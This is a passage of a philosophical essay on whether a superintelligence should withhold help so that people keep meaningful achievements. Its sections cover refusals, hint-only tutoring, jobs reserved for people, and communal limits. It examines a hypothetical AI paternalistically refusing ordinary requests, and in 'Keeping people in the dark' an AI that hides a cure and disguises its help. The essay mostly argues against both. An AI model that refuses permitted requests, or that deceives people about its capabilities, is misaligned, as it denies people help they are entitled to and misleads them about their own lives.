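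Refusing someone who made no such arrangement is much harder to justify. A defender might say that declining to help is not interfering, because a neighbour who won't solve my crossword does me no wrong. But the neighbour has her own life to lead, and I can ask someone else. A superintelligence could give me the answer with almost no effort, so its only reason for refusing would be that it thinks the struggle is good for me. If nobody else can help, its opinion decides whether I get the answer.

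A refusal may also reduce the value of the achievement it is meant to protect, because an achievement may be worth less to someone who didn't want it or had no choice about attempting it. Even on an objective list like Rice's, a refusal may protect achievement but reduce autonomy, which is also on the list. In the model, refusing to help the crossword solver was worth 4.5 more than telling her the answer. If her loss of autonomy and her annoyance outweigh that 4.5, the machine should just tell her.

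Children are a partial exception, because they can't yet judge what they will value later. A machine might reasonably refuse to do a nine-year-old's homework. It might also refuse to keep an adult so dependent on it that he could no longer decide anything for himself. But his dependence would be a reason to help him recover his judgement, not a reason to refuse ordinary requests from people who can already judge for themselves.

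Often the person who asks for help is not the person who loses the achievement. If the telephone company asks for Nora's theorem, the machine must disappoint one of them. It could compromise by giving the company better software for routing calls and keeping the proof to itself. Nora could then still be the first to show other mathematicians a proof, but she couldn't save the company money, because the software would already have done so. This compromise works for puzzles that people mostly want to solve themselves, but not for cures that people want to receive.

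Refusal also does little if other machines will help. Someone whose machine won't tell her the answer can ask her neighbour's, and once any machine publishes a discovery, nobody else can be the first to make it. To leave a field open for human discovery, every capable machine would have to hold back, or one authority would have to control them all. That would take much more power over people's access to knowledge than a parent uses when she lets a child struggle with a shoe.

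### Teaching instead of doing

A machine can also respond to a request by teaching. If a student asks for the solution to an equation, the machine can suggest the next step and let her do the rest. She gets help and may keep some of the achievement.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested a system of this kind in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They randomly assigned classes, with nearly a thousand students in total, at a high school in Turkey to one of three ways of practising mathematics. Some students had only their books and notes. Some could use a chatbot built on GPT-4 that would give them answers. The rest used a version that gave hints and was instructed not to reveal the answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

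During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books and notes, and students with the hints scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the hints did about as well as those without AI. Withholding the answers seems to have prevented most of the damage, but it didn't make students better at working alone than practising with books and notes would have.

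The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers, because the version with hints also had the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. Making students find everything for themselves also isn't always best. In experiments in the 1980s, John Sweller and Graham Cooper found that beginners in algebra often learned more efficiently by studying complete solutions than by solving similar problems. A good tutor might show a beginner the answer at first, then withhold answers once she has learned more.

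These experiments test skill, so they can show whether a student will be able to solve an equation tomorrow, but not whether solving it is worth more because she did it herself. They give a machine a reason to withhold answers only if the skill is useful or good to have. Schools want students to manage without a chatbot partly because they may have to. If nobody ever has to, the reason must be that understanding mathematics is good in itself, that people need it to supervise machines, or that the student wants to learn.

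Teaching may give students such a good start that they have less left to achieve by themselves. Hemmingsen discusses a similar worry about virtue. Suppose moral development runs from 0 to 100, and children in a just society start at 10. If only earned virtue has the higher value, these children seem to have missed the chance to earn the first ten points. But they lose out only because the scale stops at 100. Mathematics has no obvious top, so a student whose tutor quickly brings her to the level of today's professors can, like Karlan's gymnasts, go on to something harder.

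*David Udell's Shortform* says that studying for the sake of learning would be "just masochism" in a world like Bostrom's, where a machine could supply the knowledge directly. If so, a tutor that offers only hints is also withholding knowledge, and it needs the same justification as a machine that withholds a proof. A student's wish to work out geometry for herself is enough justification. But if a man asks whether the mole on his back is cancerous, the machine should tell him, because he has given it no reason to withhold the answer.

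## Whether tasks deliberately left to people would be worth having

A superintelligence might leave some tasks undone so that people can achieve something by doing them. The value of these achievements may depend on what people know about the arrangement and whether they agreed to it. People might know why the tasks were left to them but have had no say, the superintelligence might hide the reason from them, or they might have chosen the arrangement together beforehand.

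A task left to people should at least meet a need that already exists. If a storm washes away a footpath and a machine leaves the repair to the villagers, it is withholding help with a problem they already have. Nobody who cared about the villagers would have the machine wash the path away itself to give them something to repair, because that would harm them. Bostrom also imagines an AI designing challenges for people, which he calls artificial purpose. These challenges do no such harm, but they don't involve withholding help either, since nobody needed them met before the AI invented them.

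### Jobs kept for the worker's sake

In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) ask whether society should protect people's work from AI to preserve their self-esteem. They define self-esteem as taking pride in one's attainments or advantages. They illustrate four ways people get it from work. A janitor is proud of supporting his family. Elena, the narrator of an Elena Ferrante novel, becomes a writer largely to impress her friend Lila. Sherlock Holmes is proud of using his unusual powers of deduction. Doctors are proud of saving lives, and a radiologist who detects breast cancer early may be proud of both her skill and the lives she saves.

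They then imagine a society that develops AI but keeps it out of any job where it would threaten people's sense of who they are. The janitor still has his job, but he knows a machine would clean better and that the state could pay him a basic income if he stopped. Cordasco and Véliz think he would feel he was being kept on as a favour, which can be humiliating even when well meant. Elena loses her reason to write if nobody admires writers any more. The radiologist may feel obliged to campaign for the machine that would put her out of work. Holmes keeps the most, because he can still enjoy the puzzles and take pride in abilities that few people have.

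The alternative is to stop developing AI altogether. People could then be proud of their work because they wouldn't know whether a machine would ever have surpassed them. Cordasco and Véliz reject this as unfeasible because neither countries nor companies have enough incentive to stop. They also think it is too demanding, since it would mean giving up whatever AI might do to relieve suffering. It would also keep people in jobs that many of them dislike. They cite a 2017 Gallup poll in which about 85 per cent of people did not feel engaged with their work.

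But it seems that a halt would work by preserving other people's need for the work, not by preserving uncertainty. A nurse in 1900 sat up with pneumonia patients whom a later nurse could have treated with penicillin. She would have had as much reason for pride if she had been certain that someone would one day discover such a drug, because her patients needed her that night. Once a superintelligence exists, it is too late for a halt to preserve that need.

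Cordasco and Véliz's view is closer than it looks to that of *All Play and No Work?*, which favours slowing AI down. If a machine undermines people's work just by existing, keeping it out of hospitals won't protect that work, and the only way to do so is not to build the machine.

### Achievement, recognition and contribution

People can achieve a great deal without being proud of it, so losing self-esteem need not mean losing achievement. Elena seems to lose only recognition. Her novels are as good, and as hard to write, as they would have been if no machine could write. Cordasco and Véliz add that she might not lose recognition either, since readers may prefer novels by people because people wrote them. They think such a preference is less likely where everyone can say exactly what a good result is, as with clean floors.

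The janitor's cleaning, by contrast, is worth as much as it always was, judged by the factors that Danaher and Nyholm use. The floors get just as dirty, he cleans them by his own effort, and under the policy they would stay dirty if he didn't. The people who use the building have the same reason to thank him. But his family no longer depends on his work, because they would have enough to live on if he stayed at home. That is due to the basic income, not the cleaning machine, and a generous welfare state without any AI would have the same effect. Charles Murray, from whom the example comes, complains that such security takes away people's chance to make a difference, but few people would leave families in poverty to restore that chance.

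The radiologist has a more serious problem. Suppose that 1,000 women with early breast cancer have scans, and that she would find 900 of the cancers and the machine 950. While the machine stays switched off, 900 women owe their diagnosis to her, which is far better than if nobody read the scans. But 50 fewer women are diagnosed than if the machine read them, and the policy keeps it off for her benefit. The tumours are as hard to find as ever, and on Bradford's account her work is still an achievement. If she can't take pride in it, the reason is that she knows the machine would have found more of the cancers, and recognition from her colleagues wouldn't change that.

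Self-esteem is therefore a poor measure of what protected work is worth. Cordasco and Véliz are right that the janitor and the radiologist have less to be proud of, but this is mostly because they contribute less than they used to, compared with what machines would do in their place. If the machine read scans exactly as well as the radiologist for less money, protecting her job would waste money but hurt nobody.

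Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, makes a related argument about governments that guarantee everyone a job. Some good things lose their value when people have a right to them. Most people want to be loved, but a declaration of love is worth little from someone who has a duty to make it. Similarly, a guaranteed job may earn no esteem if others regard it as a handout. Desmond admits that this is partly conjecture and that it applies only to societies where people see guaranteed jobs that way. Because there are few job guarantees to study, he relies on research suggesting that preferential hiring can make its beneficiaries doubt their abilities and lead others to presume them incompetent.

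That research may have little bearing on tasks that machines leave to people. Preferential hiring sets some workers apart from colleagues hired in the usual way. If machines held back from everyone's work, nobody would stand out as needing protection, and people could go on judging each other by human standards.

Desmond also reports two replies from the philosopher Gregory Kavka: that a guaranteed job is surely a better source of self-esteem than no job, and that people are likely to judge a worker more by what he does than by how he was hired. The first reply fits Scripter's worry about people who have built their lives around their work and can't easily take up anything else. A lorry driver five years from retirement may be glad to keep his route even if he knows it was deliberately left to a person. As long as he drives about as safely as the machine would, letting him work until he retires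 seems a small kindness.

The dispute is older than the current worries about AI. Arneson (1990) defended state-guaranteed jobs for poor people who can't find work, partly against the objection that people can't maintain their self-esteem unless they earn their keep in the market. According to Quartz's *The idea that everyone should have a job is so common*, Jon Elster held that public works like those of the Great Depression don't satisfy people's desire to contribute to others' lives. But those programmes built roads and bridges that people used for decades, so a man who worked on a bridge contributed something, even if the government hired him mainly because he was out of work. No machine then could have built the bridge better for almost nothing, as one could in a world with a superintelligence.

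### Swimsuits and tweed

People already protect some human roles from machines and other aids, often without humiliating anyone. In 2009, many swimmers wore polyurethane suits that helped them float, and they set 43 world records at one championship in Rome. The sport's governing body banned the suits from 2010. The ban keeps races a test of swimming, and although swimmers know it makes them slower, people don't think less of their victories.

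Crafts work differently because the customer gets something to use. A 1993 Act of Parliament reserves the name Harris Tweed for cloth that islanders in the Outer Hebrides have woven by hand at home. The weavers may use looms but have to power them themselves. The Act doesn't stop anyone from weaving tweed by machine, so people who just want a warm jacket can still get one. It protects the weavers by ensuring that customers who want handwoven cloth can identify it.

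This human touch, which Danaher and Nyholm recommend, puts the weaver in a much better position than the janitor. Her customers want something a machine can't supply, so her job doesn't depend on anyone withholding a better product. The same is true of presents. According to The Independent, Bostrom thinks that people in his utopia could still make a gift by hand to express a feeling for someone they care about. But the weaver's customers may stop caring how she makes the cloth, and she would then have to compete with a machine.

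The radiologist can't take much hope from either example. Swimmers can ban a better suit because their speed doesn't affect anyone else, and weavers can keep working by hand because customers are free to choose between handmade and machine-made cloth. Her patients need a diagnosis, and hardly any would choose a less accurate one because a person had made it.

### Keeping people in the dark

Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-esteem has value in itself only when it rests on beliefs that track the truth. In their view, it is a kind of appraisal, which a person may or may not merit, and it helps people hold themselves to standards. If knowing about the machine hurts the radiologist, she might try to protect her self-esteem by underrating the machine's accuracy, or by persuading herself that patients would never trust it with a matter of life and death. But if she arranges to think well of herself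 whatever the facts are, she is treating self-esteem as merely a way to be happy, like someone who plugs into Nozick's experience machine to feel needed.

They add that such a policy would work unequally, because psychologists have found less self-serving bias in Asian samples than in Western ones.

This is convincing about self-esteem, but an achievement depends on what someone does as well as what she believes. Suppose that a superintelligence has a cure and hides it, and that John, who suspects nothing, finds the same cure after twenty years of research. Unlike someone in an experience machine, John had patients who were really ill and did research that was really difficult. His patients would have kept dying without him, as he believed, because the superintelligence was never going to help them. If he had known about the hidden cure, the sensible way to help them would have been to demand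 it rather than spend twenty years in the laboratory.

Concealment therefore preserves more achievement than openness. John is wrong about why his patients depended on him. He thinks nobody could have saved the people who died during those twenty years, and he may have comforted their families by telling them so.

Secret help would be worse for John's achievement than secretly withheld help. If the machine had secretly steered his experiments towards the right molecule, he would be wrong about how he found the cure and would owe much of his success to help he didn't know about. He would be like the archer whose arrow one gust of wind blows off course and another blows back. A machine meant to give people real achievements would have to avoid interfering in their work, however much it hid from them.

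The effect of a hidden backup depends on whether it is used. A climber might not know that a machine will catch her if she slips. If she never slips, the climb is all her own and as frightening as any other. If she does slip, the machine has to disguise the rescue as luck, perhaps by letting her land on soft snow. After a few such escapes, she will think that mountains are safer than they are and that she is a better climber than she is. She may pass both beliefs on to her pupils.

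A machine that valued achievement could accept some of this without contradicting itself, because it might treat true beliefs as one good among several. People often make small trades of this kind. A father who knows the answer to a riddle may pretend to be puzzled while his daughter works it out, and hardly anyone would call that a betrayal.

John's case is much harder to defend. People who value a real climb above a convincing false memory of one usually want their lives to be what they believe them to be. John's research is real, which satisfies this wish, but the machine violates it by letting him believe that no one else could have helped. He would surely object if he could, since he wanted his patients to be saved more than he wanted to be the one who saved them.

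To hide what it could do, a superintelligence would also have to mislead everyone who studied computers, medicine or the superintelligence itself. This would spoil their achievements in understanding the world to protect other people's achievements in changing it. If the truth came out, John would learn what had been lost because of his twenty years of work.

People can often get the benefit of ignorance without anyone lying to them. Nora can ask the machine not to tell her whether it has proved her conjecture, just as people ask their friends not to give away the end of a film. She knows there is something she hasn't heard, so she has no false beliefs about her own life. Cordasco and Véliz's complaint about self-deception doesn't apply to her either, because she wants to work out a proof, not merely feel proud of one.

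### Choosing the limits together

In *The Grasshopper*, the philosopher Bernard Suits described playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. On his account, a game has a goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that may forbid the most efficient way of reaching that goal, such as dropping the ball in by hand. The players accept the rules because the game would be impossible without them.

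Cordasco and Véliz use this account to explain why games can give people the self-esteem that protected jobs can't. They say that games are meaningful when pursued for their own sake, but jobs are not. A marathon runner, like the janitor, knows there is an easier way to get the result, but she isn't embarrassed about it.

Running can be worthwhile even though machines are faster, partly because the runner chose to run and partly because nobody needs her to arrive. Choosing a task doesn't remove other people's need for the result. If radiologists and patients voted unanimously to keep the machine switched off, the radiologist would be working by choice, but 50 of every 1,000 women with cancer would still go undiagnosed. It would be better for her to read the scans after the machine has read them, much as people solve chess puzzles taken from games that ended long ago. She would keep her skill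 but contribute nothing to her patients.

Cordasco and Véliz admit that a life made up only of games might feel somewhat empty, and *All Play and No Work?* rejects retreating into a "utopia of games". Repairing the broken footpath would give the villagers something between a game and ordinary work. They could ask their machines to leave the path to them unless somebody gets hurt. Laying stone on a steep slope is hard and takes skill, and when they finish, people can walk to the next village again. Nobody has tricked them into the work or left it to them as a favour they didn't want. The need is small enough that waiting a few weeks does little harm.

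But an individual can't always make such a choice alone, because refusing help can put them at a disadvantage, and others who accept it can take away the benefit of refusing. A swimmer who refused the new suit in 2009 might have swum as well as ever and lost. A villager who wants to mend the path himself can't do so if his neighbour has already had a machine mend it. Employers face a similar problem, according to Cordasco and Véliz. Society might be better off with machines that work alongside people, but each company finds it cheaper to do without the people.

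Promises don't solve this when many people are involved. Suppose 10,000 mathematicians agree to work on a conjecture without machines, and each has a one in 10,000 chance in any year of asking a machine and publishing its proof. The chance that all of them keep the agreement for a year is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. Over the three years Nora needs, it falls to about 5 per cent. To protect the conjecture, the machines would have to refuse everyone, including people who had never promised anything. Solitary pursuits don't have this problem, because someone who wants to do a crossword without help can do so whatever her neighbours do.

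### People who never agreed

A rule that binds everyone will bind some people who voted against it. Suppose one of the villagers uses a wheelchair. She can't leave the village by the path until it has a proper surface, and she can't carry stone. She would bear most of the burden of the arrangement and have no share in the achievement, and a vote of two hundred to one would not make that fair. The machine could take her wherever she wants to go in the meantime. The others would still have their task, and they would have little reason to object.

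When a community reserves a task for people, it can exempt those who object if a machine can help one person without doing the task for everyone. For example, a machine could tell an impatient reader the answer to a puzzle, as long as she kept it to herself. But if it repaired a village path for one villager, it would reopen the path for all of them. If the people who object can't get what they need in some other way, the majority should let machines do the task. A majority also shouldn't reserve dangerous or demeaning work for people. According to Tasioulas's essay for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, people may even have a duty to hand such work over to machines.

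The Amish are probably the best-known example of a community that limits its use of machines. Each congregation decides which technologies its members may use, and many of them farm with horses. People join as adults, by baptism, so in principle everyone bound by the rules has accepted them. Amish families go to hospital when they are seriously ill, so they apply their limits less strictly when the need is greatest.

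Their children have less choice. Many leave school at about fourteen, which makes it harder to find other work if they decide not to join. People who leave after baptism may be shunned by their own families. A community that limited help from a superintelligence could make leaving easier by giving every child a full education and letting anyone who left use that help immediately. Its children would still grow up without some of the things machines could give them. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* mentions Bostrom's case of a child who would be better off with an AI nanny than with her parents. If every parent in the village agreed to do without such nannies, the agreement would reflect the parents' wishes but not the child's. That may be acceptable if the only harm is that she learns to read a year later, but not if she is less likely to survive.

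If achievement were all that mattered, concealment would be the best of these arrangements. It lets John cure a disease, whereas a collective choice mainly lets people mend paths, put on plays, compete at sports and prove theorems that nobody urgently needs. But a collective choice preserves nearly everything that makes those smaller achievements worth having. The work is difficult, people do it themselves, some of it is useful to others, and they know why it was left to them. The drawbacks are delays and minor inconveniences, the burden on those who disagree, and the machines' power to refuse people who ask for help. People also give up the chance to end serious suffering themselves, because no vote could justify leaving it unrelieved for that purpose.

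People have to choose the limits themselves. Cordasco and Véliz suggest that people with more free time could take part in citizens' assemblies, where ordinary members of the public debate a question and reach a decision. A superintelligence could tell an assembly what each possible rule would lead to, and could probably predict how its members would vote. But if it set the rule for them, they would not have chosen it. An assembly would also have to meet again from time to time, because villagers born after the first vote would otherwise be in the janitor's position, with work that other people had decided to keep for them.
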